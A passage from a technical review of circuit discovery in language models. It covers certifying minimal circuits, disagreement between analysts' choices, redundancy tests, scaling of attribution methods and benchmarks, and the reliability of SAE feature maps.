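| 94% | 4 points | about 290 |
| 92% | 2 points | about 1,260 |
| 91% | 1 point | about 5,230 |

Halving the gap roughly quadruples the effort needed to establish the claim. In practice, He and colleagues needed between 3.5 and 19 times the minimum.

Most studies score circuits on a fixed batch of prompts and report those that pass a threshold. This is unreliable for circuits near the threshold, partly because picking the best of many candidates favours those that scored well by chance. When the best circuit's true success rate was half a percentage point below the threshold, this method produced a false claim 38% of the time with 100 prompts and 16% with 2,000.

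Rejecting every rival can be feasible because most small sets of heads fail badly. A pair that succeeds at least 90% of the time would fail its first two tests at most 1% of the time, so failing both is enough to reject it at the 5% level. The researcher doesn't need to adjust for the number of pairs tested, because wrongly claiming that no rival pair succeeds this often would require rejecting a particular pair that does, and the test of that pair already limits the chance of this to 5%.

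The researchers applied these methods to seven instruction-tuned language models with up to 7.6 billion parameters. They certified 220 of 223 claims that a small set of heads was sufficient, using between 32 and about 45,000 interventions for each. Before testing a claim, they registered how many interventions they expected to need, and the actual number fell within the predicted range 89% of the time. Ruling out every head individually took about 1,000 interventions per model. Ruling out every pair took between 100,000 and 300,000, because the models had between 56,280 and 165,600 pairs. A model with 336 heads has 56,280 pairs but almost 6.3 million sets of three, so this approach soon becomes impractical for larger circuits.

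The results also show that the smallest circuit can be unique. The group compared GPT-2 Small with five models of the same architecture, which were trained identically except for their random seeds. All six chose the right name at least 98.9% of the time. At a threshold of 90%, GPT-2 Small needed three heads and the other five needed two. In each of those five, exactly one pair of heads reached the threshold.

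That uniqueness depends on a narrow definition. The sets contain only heads that carry the answer at the last token, so they omit most of the 26 heads in Wang and colleagues' circuit. Raising the threshold to 95% changed the result, with some of the five models needing two heads and others three. In one model, the number went from two to three and back during the second half of training. Knowing the certified size doesn't identify the circuit either, because several sets of three heads might all be sufficient in GPT-2 Small.

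### Changing the analyst's choices

In larger circuits, where exhaustive tests are impossible, researchers can at least check whether different reasonable choices lead to the same result. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, did this for indirect-object identification in GPT-2 Small, varying seven choices:

- the quantity that the search optimises
- the kind of ablation
- the altered prompts that supply replacement values
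- the measure of performance
- the threshold on that measure
- the wording of the prompts
- the random sample of prompts

Every option came from a published implementation. Of the 15,840 combinations that ran, 7,561 produced a circuit that met its threshold. A fixed rule then turned each circuit into a short statement of its size and whether it lay mainly in early, middle or late layers.

These statements differed in 73.2% of pairs. The most common statement, with 41.1% of the total, described a large circuit in the early layers, and the second most common, with 28.5%, described a small circuit in the late layers. Standardising the performance measure reduced disagreement more than standardising any other choice, but 59.4% of pairs still differed. Drawing a new sample of prompts made almost no difference.

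The median overlap between two circuits was 4%, where overlap is the number of connections in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. This figure is low partly because the circuits varied in size, from 10 connections to 10,000. A circuit of 10 connections can have an overlap of at most 0.1% with one of 10,000, even if the larger circuit contains all of the smaller one.

Size also explains much of the disagreement between the statements. Among circuits of the same size, the statements differed in about 27% of pairs, compared with 42% for random circuits. All 2,692 circuits with at least 5,000 connections produced the same statement. A fairer estimate is therefore that analysts who agree on a size would disagree about a quarter of the time, rather than three-quarters. That is still a lot for a statement that only identifies which third of the model a behaviour comes from. Mahale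 tested one model on one task, so the rate could be very different elsewhere.

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) compared two attribution methods on five models of 2 to 4 billion parameters and six tasks, including addition, Boolean logic and school science questions. One method was based on integrated gradients. The other, relevance patching, uses a different rule to pass scores backwards through the layers. The circuits of attention heads and MLPs that the two methods found for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23. Circuits that the integrated-gradients method found for two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56. The choice of method therefore affected the circuit more than the choice of task did.

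They also measured how much a circuit changes from one prompt to the next. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they selected the highest-scoring 10% of parts. They then defined the task's circuit as the parts selected for at least half of the prompts. The table gives the results for integrated gradients.

| Measure | Heads and MLPs | Individual MLP neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Median share of a prompt's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit | 88.6% | 3.9% |
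| Extra loss of accuracy from removing the task's own circuit instead of another task's | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |

Circuits made of heads and MLPs were consistent across prompts, but removing a different task's circuit damaged performance on a task almost as much as removing its own circuit. In Llama 3.2 3B, all six task circuits shared 17 parts, 14 of them whole MLPs. The search may therefore keep finding the same parts because nearly everything the model does depends on them. Neuron circuits were much more task-specific, but they shared few neurons across prompts. SAE features in Gemma 2 2B gave similar results.

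Finding the same circuit each time is weak evidence that it explains a particular task, unless it also differs from the circuits for other tasks. If the circuit varies, the result is ambiguous, because the model may really use different neurons for different prompts.

Even the rule for breaking ties can determine whether two circuits look alike. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) trained transformers to predict the next step of short logical proofs in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. They compared a model trained with all its weights with one whose training held 75% of the weights at zero.

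When researchers selected the ten highest-scoring attention heads in each of two models, the overlap was 0.666, or about eight heads in common. But many heads had the same score, and the software broke ties by position in the list, so it tended to pick the same positions in both models. When the researchers broke ties at random, using the same models and scores, the overlap fell to 0.028, or about half a head on average.

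Sheng and Fu also compared groups of connections. The overlap between the models was 0.163, against a random baseline of 0.155. Two searches on the same model had a higher overlap, 0.78 to 0.80, but the random baseline was also higher, at 0.75 to 0.77. An overlap score is hard to interpret without such a baseline.

Some of their other findings were more robust. They compared three ways of preparing a model for reinforcement learning, which trains it by rewarding correct answers, and ranked the resulting models by circuit size. The ranking stayed the same when they repeated the search or represented attention heads differently. In a sparse model, they also removed the parts that appeared in the circuits for multi-rule proofs but not in the circuits for the corresponding single rules. Accuracy on the multi-rule proofs fell from at least 97.5% to between 29.5% and 94%, depending on the task,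 while accuracy on single rules stayed above 99%. A claim about what a group of parts contributes can therefore be well supported even if another search would have found somewhat different parts.

### Different connections, one mechanism

Defenders of circuit discovery can reply that a list of connections is too detailed a description of a mechanism. In the OR network, u and v do the same thing, so a researcher who finds either one can correctly say that the network copies its input to its output. On this view, searches that find different connections may still lead to the same description of what the model does.

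The best evidence for this reply comes from Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. They studied a copying task in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Each prompt contained five random words, a target word, ten more random words and then the first five again, and the model had to produce the target. They drew the words from one of four frequency ranges, from rare to common, or from a mixture of all four. In each model, they ran the circuit search three times on fresh words for each of these five conditions, which gave 75 circuits in total.

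The circuits differed even between runs of the same condition. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, their average overlap was 0.385 within a condition and 0.366 between conditions. Only 21% to 27% of connections appeared in all three runs of a condition. This is consistent with a 2025 variance analysis by Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, which Bayat Makou and colleagues cite as finding that gradient-based attribution scores vary widely between inputs.

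However, the differences had little effect on performance. The researchers started with the connections found in all five conditions, then added those found in only one. In the largest model, this raised accuracy by an average of 76 percentage points on words from that condition and 73 points on words from the others. Adding the same number of random connections instead raised accuracy by one point. Across all five models, circuits from repeated runs also did about as well on one another's test prompts as on their own.

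In another test, which did not depend on the circuits, the researchers copied the residual stream from a prompt with words of one frequency into a prompt with words of another. In the four larger models, the output followed the copied activations at least 94% of the time, about as often as when both prompts had words of the same frequency. The models evidently store the answer in the same form for rare and common words.

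The researchers checked that their method could detect different mechanisms by training small transformers on a task with two rules. Depending on the first token of the prompt, the model had to either copy a word from the prompt or give an answer from a memorised table. They confirmed by ablation that six of these models relied mainly on attention for one rule and on MLPs for the other. Circuits for the same rule had an overlap of 0.79, compared with 0.21 for circuits for different rules, and connections specific to one rule did not help with the other. This control makes the main result much more convincing because it shows that the method doesn't always find a common mechanism.

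An older study supports the same view. According to Bayat Makou and colleagues, Tigges and colleagues (2024) tracked the circuits for indirect-object identification and for naming the next item in a series, in models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, over 300 billion tokens of training. Individual components changed over time, but the algorithms remained stable.

The copying circuits are not fully interchangeable. In the largest model, circuits from the two rarer groups of words were 92.1% accurate on the two more common groups, but circuits from the common groups were only 71.7% accurate on the rare ones. The researchers attribute this to the larger size of the circuits for rare words, which seems plausible, but a circuit found on common words still leaves out something that matters for rare ones. Their search also kept or removed each connection at all token positions together, so it could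 have missed differences in where the models use a connection. Copying is also an unusually simple task with a well-known mechanism. A second experiment, on subject–verb agreement, gave similar transfer results but did not include the test of swapped activations.

Circuits made of the same components do not necessarily perform the same computation. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite work by Franco and colleagues (2026) in which the same attention head, used for indirect-object identification, carried different internal signals for different sentence templates.

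Mahale rejects the idea that the GPT-2 circuits all carry the same mechanism, because they got different prompts right. If they shared a mechanism, we might expect them to succeed and fail on the same prompts. Their average agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was only 0.015, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

This argument is weaker than the number suggests. Among the smallest circuits, average accuracy was about 51%, little better than chance for a choice between two names, and a third of all the circuits had only 10 connections. Two circuits that perform at chance will have a kappa near 0 whatever the full model does. Among the largest circuits, average accuracy was 95%. Two such circuits with independent mistakes would agree on 0.95² + 0.05², or 90.5%, of prompts, and the observed agreement was 92%. A low kappa at that accuracy shows only that the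 circuits' few mistakes fell on different prompts, which could happen even if they shared a mechanism.

Before comparing circuits, researchers should check that each one meets the same standard of faithfulness under the same ablation, because a circuit that can't do the task isn't a rival explanation of how the model does it. Bayat Makou and colleagues repeated their search with integrated gradients and compared the resulting circuits with originals of the same size. In the models with more than 160 million parameters, the new circuits recovered only 2% to 15% of the full model's accuracy, so their low overlap with the originals is weak evidence that several good circuits exist.

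### Telling redundancy from instability

Two searches can return different circuits because the model has several components that do the same job, or because the search keeps components that the model doesn't need. Repeating the search can't distinguish these explanations. In the OR network, a search in random order would return u half the time and v the other half because either one is enough to produce the output, but the variation would look like noise.

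The copying study partly answers this question. It removed each of the 75 circuits from the full model in turn, and accuracy fell to 0.44% or less every time. If the models had contained a second, completely separate route, as the OR network does, removing the first would have left the behaviour intact. Any redundancy therefore probably lies in replaceable connections around a shared core. In every model except the smallest, connections that appeared in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the accuracy gap between the strictest core and the full circuit. However, the study removed connections by patching in activations from altered prompts, which can itself cause damage (see the earlier section on ablation).

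If circuits A and B are both faithful, the decisive experiment is to ablate the parts found only in A, then those found only in B, then both groups at once, leaving the rest of the model intact each time.

| Parts removed from the full model | Result if the two groups back each other up | Result if the search kept unneeded parts |
|---|---|---|
| Only those specific to A | Little change | Little change |
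| Only those specific to B | Little change | Little change |
| Both groups | Large drop | Little change |

The large drop counts as evidence of redundancy only if removing a matched control set of similarly ranked parts does much less damage. If removing only the parts specific to A causes a large drop, the model depends on those parts, and B is not a full alternative. B's high score may then depend on the kind of ablation used.

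Bayat Makou and colleagues say that their results are consistent with redundancy in the model, but that only targeted ablation of several circuits would provide specific evidence for it. This test requires two faithful circuits that overlap as little as possible, which ordinary searches may not produce. Sheng and Fu cite a method by Chen and colleagues (2026) that looks for alternative circuits by penalising overlap during the search.

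If the double removal causes a large drop, the researcher should report both circuits and state that either is enough. If it causes little change, they should drop the parts that A and B don't share and test whether the shared parts are faithful by themselves. Either result would settle how A and B are related, but a third faithful circuit might still exist.

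## Evidence that circuit discovery scales

Ruling out rival circuits takes far more experiments than finding one, and researchers also want to explain thousands of behaviours in models much larger than GPT-2 Small. Both require methods that scale, but papers use "scale" in several senses, which need different evidence.

| Sense of "scales" | Typical evidence | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
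| Larger models | The method runs on 14 billion parameters | Whether its circuits are right there |
| More behaviours | A program returns thousands of circuits | How many are faithful |
| More features | A dictionary has a million entries | How many affect the output |
| Lower computing cost | Scoring takes three passes instead of thousands | How large the errors are |
| Less human labour | A program finds or labels the parts | How often people would have to correct it |
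| Steady accuracy | Faithfulness holds up as the model or task grows | Whether it would hold on other kinds of prompt |

Running a circuit discovery method on a large model shows only that the method can run at that scale. Other improvements in scalability also matter little unless the method stays accurate.

### From patching every connection to using gradients

The most direct way to score a part is to patch it. If m is the logit difference, the part's indirect effect is

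IE = m(original prompt, with the part patched) − m(original prompt).

Measuring the effect of patching one connection on one pair of prompts takes one forward pass. GPT-2 Small has 32,491 direct connections between its input, heads, MLPs and output, counting each head's query, key and value inputs separately. Patching each connection on 100 pairs of prompts would therefore take over three million forward passes.

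Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) automated the search in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*. Their algorithm, ACDC, works backwards through the model:

1. Start at the output and patch one of the connections that lead into it.
2. Measure how far the model's predictions move, usually with the KL divergence.
3. If they move less than a chosen threshold, delete the connection permanently. Otherwise restore it.
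4. Repeat for the other connections, then for the parts further back, until the search reaches the input.

ACDC still needs up to one pass per connection, and it has to run them one after another because each decision depends on the earlier deletions. The advantage of this dependence is that ACDC would keep one of the two units in the OR network from the previous section, whereas a threshold applied to their separate effects would discard both.

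Conmy and colleagues concluded that ACDC recovers "most of" the circuits that researchers had found by hand. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) makes a stronger claim, describing the rediscovered circuits for indirect objects and the greater-than task as complete. The hand-made circuits are also an imperfect standard. Shi and colleagues' tests showed that the hand-made circuits for both tasks contained connections that researchers could remove with little effect, so an algorithm that omits some of them may not be wrong.

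Attribution patching, the gradient method described in the first section, replaces the separate passes with a straight-line estimate:

estimated IE = g × (a_other − a_original),

where a is the part's activation on each prompt and g is the gradient of m with respect to that activation on the original prompt.

The estimate fails where m has saturated (levelled off), as in the OR network. Suppose m = min(1, a), and a is 3 on the original prompt and 0 on the other. Patching a lowers m from 1 to 0, so the true effect is −1. But the gradient at a = 3 is 0, so the estimated effect is 0.

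Integrated gradients reduce this error by averaging the gradient over several points. With ten points at 0, 0.3, 0.6 and so on up to 2.7, the gradient is 1 at the first four and 0 at the other six. The average is 0.4, so the estimate is 0.4 × (−3) = −1.2. This is 20% too large in size, but much closer to the true value of −1 than 0 is, and more points would bring it closer still.

The table compares the cost for one pair of prompts in GPT-2 Small, using five points for integrated gradients.

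| Method | Approximate number of passes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Patching every connection | 32,491 | Tests each connection alone |
| ACDC | Up to 32,491, in sequence | Result depends on order and threshold |
| Attribution patching | 3 | Saturated gradients |
| Integrated gradients from the model's input | 5 | Scores each connection alone |
| Integrated gradients at each layer | 60 | Scores each connection alone |

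Integrated gradients do not solve the problem of interactions. If m = a × b and both activations fall from 1 to 0, patching either one changes m by −1, and so does patching both. Adding the separate effects gives −2, which overstates the joint effect. In the OR network, adding them understates it, because the separate effects are 0 and the joint effect is −1. Even perfect scores for single connections can therefore give a wrong estimate of a circuit's effect.

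Some methods instead learn a mask, which gives each connection a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of its signal gets through. They train all the numbers together to preserve the model's output while keeping few connections. This accounts for interactions between connections but needs more memory and more passes.

### Scores on the MIB benchmark

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) compared these methods in *MIB* using the same models, prompts and patched values. The tasks were identifying indirect objects, adding and subtracting numbers of up to two digits, answering multiple-choice questions whose answers are in the prompt, and answering school science questions from the ARC dataset. The models were GPT-2 Small, Qwen 2.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and a small model built to contain a known circuit.

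To score a method, the researchers used its rankings to build ten circuits, keeping between 0.1% and 100% of the connections. They measured the faithfulness f of each and calculated

CMD = ∫ |1 − f(k)| dk,

where k is the share of connections kept, from 0 to 1. A score of 0 means that the circuits matched the full model at every size. Random rankings scored about 0.7.

| Method | GPT-2, indirect objects | Qwen, indirect objects | Llama, indirect objects | Llama, harder ARC questions |
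|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Patching every connection | 0.02 | 0.49 | not run | not run |
| Attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.18 |
| Integrated gradients from the input | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.22 |
| Integrated gradients at each layer | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.37 |
| Learned mask | 0.03 | 0.03 | not run | not run |

Integrated gradients from the input had the best average across the benchmark. Patching connections one at a time measures each effect exactly, but it did best on GPT-2 Small and poorly on Qwen. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have used too few prompts because the method is so slow, and that the effects of individual connections may not predict what happens when many are removed at once.

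The Llama results are encouraging about scaling to larger models, but less so about scaling to other behaviours. With integrated gradients from the input, the score was 0.00 on both indirect objects and arithmetic, so moving to 8 billion parameters did no visible harm. On the same model, the score worsened to 0.11 for the easier science questions and 0.22 for the harder ones. A test that increased only the size of the model would have missed this decline.

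CMD is also a poor measure of how well a method finds small circuits, which are the ones people can hope to understand. Circuits with more than half of the connections determine about half of the score, because k runs evenly from 0 to 1. If a method's circuits recovered none of the model's performance until they included over 1% of the connections, this would add only about 0.01 to its CMD. Anyone claiming that a method finds small circuits should report faithfulness at those sizes.

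A second part of the benchmark tests whether methods can locate a particular variable, such as the 1 carried when adding 17 and 25. If researchers replace the model's record of that 1 with its value from 30 + 47, where nothing is carried, the model should answer 32 instead of 42. In Llama, these swaps produced the predicted answer 52% of the time on average across layers when a supervised method chose the directions, compared with 52% for selected neurons and 41% for selected SAE features. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that one team in a later competition substantially improved on the benchmark's results for variables by using low-dimensional and nonlinear transformations of the activations.

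### Models with known circuits

Nobody knows the true circuit in an ordinary model, so faithfulness is only an indirect measure of accuracy. Researchers can avoid this problem by building a model around a circuit they choose. Tracr is a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer, so its user knows which parts carry out each step. InterpBench is a collection of models trained so that chosen parts carry out a given program and the rest do not affect the answer. The weights of these models look more like those of an ordinary model than the weights Tracr produces.

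Mueller and colleagues trained an InterpBench-style model to identify indirect objects, then checked how well each method ranked the true connections above the others. They measured this by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen true connection scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. Integrated gradients at each layer scored 0.81, the learned mask 0.74 and attribution patching 0.73. Patching every connection scored 0.28, worse than the average of 0.44 for random rankings.

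Models with known circuits are useful for exposing mistakes. If a method can't find the known circuit, the failure needs an explanation, which may be a fault in the test. When three search methods seemed to fail on a compiled model, Miller and colleagues traced the apparent failure to a mismatch between kinds of ablation.

Success is harder to generalise. A compiled model has one intended route to the answer, while ordinary training can produce backup routes. A compiled model also performs only one task, so its parts don't have to serve hundreds of unrelated behaviours. InterpBench models are closer to ordinary ones, but they are trained using interventions much like those used in circuit discovery, which may make their parts unusually easy to find that way.

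The MIB results give this worry some support. Integrated gradients at each layer did best on the known circuit but had the worst score of the three gradient methods on the harder science questions. Patching every connection did worst on the known circuit but best on GPT-2 Small. The ranking of methods on the artificial model didn't carry over to these cases, though one such model is too little evidence to establish that such tests are uninformative.

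### Thousands of circuits in a small model

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) made one of the best-known claims about explaining many behaviours. They trained SAEs on the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream of every layer of Pythia-70M. Their circuits consist of SAE features and error nodes, and they chose both the nodes and the connections using gradient-based estimates of their effects. Attribution patching was accurate for most nodes but underestimated effects in the first MLP and the early residual stream, so they used integrated gradients with ten points.

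They tested the method on four kinds of sentence that require subject–verb agreement. On new sentences, they replaced everything outside a circuit with its average and measured faithfulness from the third layer onwards. They report that fewer than 100 SAE nodes explained most of the model's performance, while it took about 1,500 neurons to explain half. Removing only a few of the SAE nodes from the full model eliminated its performance. These interventions provide real evidence, but only for four related tasks in a very small model.

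The circuit that the researchers interpreted in detail was less faithful. It handles sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like", where a clause separates the subject from its verb. To keep the number of features manageable, they set a high threshold, which left 86 nodes and a faithfulness of 0.21. Their account of how the model carries the subject's grammatical number past the clause therefore describes a circuit that recovers about a fifth of the behaviour. This result doesn't mean that their circuits are usually this unfaithful, but it does show that making a circuit small enough for people to read can reduce its faithfulness.

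The thousands of circuits came from a separate, automatic process that grouped pieces of text by the activations or gradients they produced in Pythia-70M, then estimated a circuit for each group. One group contained sequences in which the next item was one higher than the last, and its circuit included general features for counting upwards and narrower features for copying a pattern. Examples like this suggest that the process can lead to interesting hypotheses.

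However, the main text gives no faithfulness scores for these circuits, and Marks and colleagues call evaluating them an important open problem. The process scales in the number of circuits it can produce from raw text, but we can't tell from the agreement tests how many of the thousands are right. Measuring faithfulness on a random sample of a few hundred would give a rough answer.

The same paper describes SHIFT, a method with much stronger evidence for a narrower claim. The researchers trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses using only biographies of male professors and female nurses, so it could use gender instead of profession. They found a circuit with 67 features, read examples of text that activated each one, and judged 55 irrelevant to profession. They then ablated those 55 and tested the classifier on equal numbers of men and women in each profession.

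| Classifier | Accuracy for profession | Accuracy for gender | Accuracy for the worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| After SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| After SHIFT and retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| After ablating 55 neurons chosen using the balanced data | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on the balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The original classifier predicted gender much better than profession. After SHIFT, it predicted gender only slightly better than chance, and its accuracy for profession rose by 27 percentage points. Ablating neurons helped less, even though the researchers chose those neurons using labels that SHIFT did not use. The intervention acted directly on the classifier and changed its behaviour in the predicted way, which shows that the features mattered. But someone had to inspect all 67 features, and the test covered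 only one classifier.

### Connections that explained little in GPT-2 Small

A circuit should explain more than a list of important features because it also shows how the features affect one another. In a LessWrong post, David Udell describes trying to reproduce Marks and colleagues' algorithm in GPT-2 Small and to use the connections between features to explain ordinary text.

Udell looked at five prompts, including "Copyright (C" and "To be or not to be, that is the". For each one, he took the most influential feature near the output and checked which tokens it promoted. These matched the model's most likely next token in only two cases, a closing parenthesis and "question". He then followed the strongest connections back from those two features. Most of the connections led to features with no clear meaning, and both sets included the same feature for casual exclamations, which explains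 neither answer.

Five prompts are too few to estimate how often the method fails. Udell judged the features by reading them, but a circuit can be faithful even if its features are hard to interpret. He also looked at only the strongest feature on each prompt, although several weaker ones may together determine the answer. For "The biggest name in basketball is Michael", the top feature promoted various surnames that follow "Michael", which is at least part of an explanation.

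Udell's criticism is still relevant to claims of scale because it was mainly about the connections between features. He found that ablating features with a clear meaning had sensible effects on the output. The agreement experiments measured how well a set of nodes preserved performance, but they didn't test each connection between the nodes. A program that reports thousands of circuits therefore needs separate evidence for its connections. Udell suggests that cross-layer transcoders would work better, but they can skip steps (see the section on replacement models).

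### Circuits in larger language models

Training SAEs was the main obstacle to using Marks and colleagues' method on larger models. At three SAEs per layer, an 80-layer model needs 240. *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B*, an interim research report, used only four SAEs, all in the residual stream and about ten layers apart. It also replaced integrated gradients with a learned mask and removed the error nodes.

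Removing the error nodes makes the measure of accuracy less misleading. A poor SAE leaves more information in its error node, which counts as a single node, so it can appear to produce a smaller circuit than a better SAE would at the same faithfulness.

The researchers tested indirect objects, subject–verb agreement and two tasks that involve predicting Python code output. The learned masks needed fewer features than integrated gradients for the same faithfulness, and one circuit reached 95% with fewer than 20 features. A mask trained to reproduce an answer could do so using features that the model doesn't rely on, so they also ran a completeness test. They removed five random subsets of 14 features from both a 55-feature agreement circuit and the full model, and found mostly similar effects. Removing all 55 features from the full model reduced its logit difference to about zero. Five subsets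 are a small sample, and random tests can miss failures. Wang and colleagues' circuit passed random tests but failed when they searched for the worst subsets.

Further support comes from using the circuit to predict a mistake the model would make. The researchers inferred from the circuit that the model decides whether a name is a key in a Python dictionary by checking whether the name appears twice. They therefore wrote a dictionary in which "Ethan" was a value, so looking it up as a key should produce an error even though the name appears twice. The model gave a 66% probability to "1", the start of an age, and only 8% to the start of an error message. This tested the original 9-billion-parameter model, but the report shows only one such prompt.

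Because the method uses SAEs at only four points, a circuit shows which information the model carries forward but not where or how the model computes it. The evidence supports the claim that the method can find important representations in a 9-billion-parameter model on a few simple tasks, though not that it can trace the full computation.

Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) released *circuit-tracer*, which builds attribution graphs for models with up to 14 billion parameters, compared with 2 billion for earlier public tools. Their two demonstrations with interventions each used one prompt on Gemma 2 2B.

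In one demonstration, the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. In layers 16 to 21, the researchers multiplied the activations of the "Texas" features by −4 and raised those of the "California" features to ten times their original values. The probability of "Austin" fell from 44% to 9%, and "Sacramento" became the most likely answer at 30%. In the other demonstration, they set features for Spanish to −2 times their original values, and the model continued a Spanish sentence in English.

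Both results agree with the graphs, but they can't show how accurate graphs are in a 14-billion-parameter model. Hanna and colleagues also say that labelling and grouping features is highly manual even with the software, and that nobody yet knows how to combine graphs for individual prompts into an account of a whole task.

Automatic labelling would reduce this work, but high label scores may not show that the features are useful. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that SAEs whose directions stay close to their random starting values score nearly as well as fully trained ones on several common evaluations. Researchers who automate labelling should therefore include such an SAE as a baseline.

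The largest model in any of these studies is Llama 70B, which Uddin, Alam and Pasha (2026) test in *Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models*. They group related features into clusters, search among the clusters, and then search within the promising ones. On modular arithmetic (adding two numbers and taking the remainder after division by 113), they report that circuits kept 97% of GPT-2 Small's accuracy, 87% of Llama 7B's and 82% of Llama 70B's. ACDC ran out of memory on a model with 1.4 billion parameters.

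These figures are weak evidence of accuracy. Neither Llama circuit reaches the paper's 90% threshold for a sufficient circuit, and neither do any of its circuits for natural-language tasks. The percentages are also ratios of the circuit's accuracy to the model's, with no correction for guessing. If a model is right 40% of the time on four-choice questions, a circuit that guesses at random would have a ratio of 25/40, or 63%. Uddin and colleagues don't report the full models' accuracy or the number of test examples, so readers can't tell how much of each ratio comes from guessing.

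They acknowledge that the circuits omit attention and that using ablation both to choose and to validate a circuit is partly circular. Their results show that the search can finish on a 70-billion-parameter model. Showing that it finds the right circuits in that model would require new test prompts, a baseline for guessing and matched controls.

### False positives in an exhaustive map

In *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, Kendiukhov (2026) ablated every sufficiently active SAE feature in layer 5 of Geneformer instead of relying on estimates. Geneformer is an 18-layer transformer that represents a cell as a sequence of genes. Kendiukhov ablated the 4,065 features one at a time, using 20 cells for each, and measured the effects on features in layers 6, 11 and 17.

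The study counted a connection if the average change was more than half a standard deviation and sufficiently consistent. It found 1,393,850 connections in 17.7 hours on a laptop. Testing everything has the clear advantage of avoiding the bias in an earlier study, which traced only labelled features. Eight of the 20 most connected features had no biological label, so the earlier study would have missed them.

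Every connection in the map comes from a real intervention, unlike in most large maps. But the experiment measured changes in later features, not in Geneformer's predictions. Because the SAEs use TopK, some connections may just be features switching on or off near the cutoff, with little effect on the model. The paper also describes no correction for the number of tests and no control that ablates a random direction of the same size.

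The number of tests matters because small error rates add up. Among 4,065 features there are

4,065 × 4,064 / 2 = 8,260,080

possible pairs. If a test wrongly reports a connection for 1% of unconnected pairs, and few pairs are really connected, it will produce about 82,600 false connections. Suppose 10,000 pairs are really connected and the test detects 80% of them. The list will contain 8,000 real connections and about 82,500 false ones, so only 9% of it will be right.

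Kendiukhov's study involved even more tests, because it compared 4,065 features in one layer with 4,608 features in each of three later layers, giving up to 56.2 million possible connections. A 1% false positive rate would produce about 562,000 false connections, equal to 40% of the number reported. The actual rate is unknown and could be much lower. An ablation in a fixed network has no measurement noise, so a false positive here would be an effect that appeared in the 20 sampled cells but not in cells in general.

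Twenty cells are too few to rule out chance for individual connections, even when all of them agree. If each cell were equally likely to move in either direction, all 20 would move the same way with probability 2/2^20, or about one in 524,000. Among 56.2 million possible connections, about 107 would do so by chance.

Repeating the test on new cells can remove most of the false connections. In the example with 8.26 million pairs, a second test with the same error rates would keep 6,400 of the 8,000 real connections and about 825 of the 82,500 false ones, raising the share that is real from 9% to 89%. This works only if the errors in the two tests are independent. A feature close to a TopK cutoff may switch again on the new cells, so researchers also need to count how many connections appear when they ablate random directions of the same size.

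Checking whether a map's connections affect the model's predictions takes more work, but a random sample is enough. If a researcher intervenes on 300 randomly sampled connections in the original model and 240 of them affect the output, then an estimated 80% of the map's connections do, with a margin of error of about 5 percentage points. The margin would be almost the same for a map of ten thousand connections or ten million, so a map's size is not a good reason to leave its accuracy unmeasured.

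## Evidence that a feature matters for behaviour

A map of features and their connections can be accurate even if most of its features hardly affect what the model does. To claim that a feature is behaviourally important, researchers have to show what happens to the output when the feature changes. The table lists the kinds of evidence they offer, from weakest to strongest.

| Evidence | What it adds | What remains open |
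|---|---|---|
| The feature fires on a topic | Its activation goes along with the topic | Whether later layers respond to it |
| A probe can read the topic from the activations | The information is easy to extract | Whether the model extracts it |
| Its attribution score is high | A small change in it should affect the output | Whether a real intervention agrees |
| Ablating it changes the logits | A measured effect replaces an estimate | Whether the effect is large enough to matter |
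| Ablating it changes what the model writes or does | The behaviour depends on it for those prompts | Whether similar damage elsewhere would do the same |
| The effect is specific, grows with dose and holds on new inputs | General damage and a lucky choice of prompts become unlikely explanations | Whether it holds in other models or settings |

A probe is a simple model, usually linear, that researchers train to predict something from a network's activations, such as whether a statement is true. Gate crossing isn't in the table because it doesn't measure the output.

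Most features in a dictionary have only the weakest kind of evidence, and even that can be circular. *Case Study*, an online assessment of SAE features, points out that researchers often label a feature by reading the texts that activate it most strongly. If they call it "deception" because of those texts, the same texts can't confirm the label.

### Counting features by attribution

As the first section described, *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations* found that making a dictionary for Gemma-2-2B 64 times wider multiplied the number of firing features by 15.6 but the number of "causally active" ones by only 4.35, from 328 to 1,427. The researchers counted a feature as causally active if its attribution score passed a threshold, and they didn't ablate every feature.

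To check the scores, they intervened directly on samples of features. The scores correlated at 0.84 with the effects of patching, but at only 0.36 with the effects of setting features to zero and 0.19 with the effects of setting them to their average values. They couldn't distinguish the last correlation from zero. The low correlation for zero ablation is worrying because the score, a feature's activation multiplied by the gradient, is a linear estimate of the effect of setting that feature to zero. Agreement with patching was higher, at over 0.95, for the top 5% of features by score.

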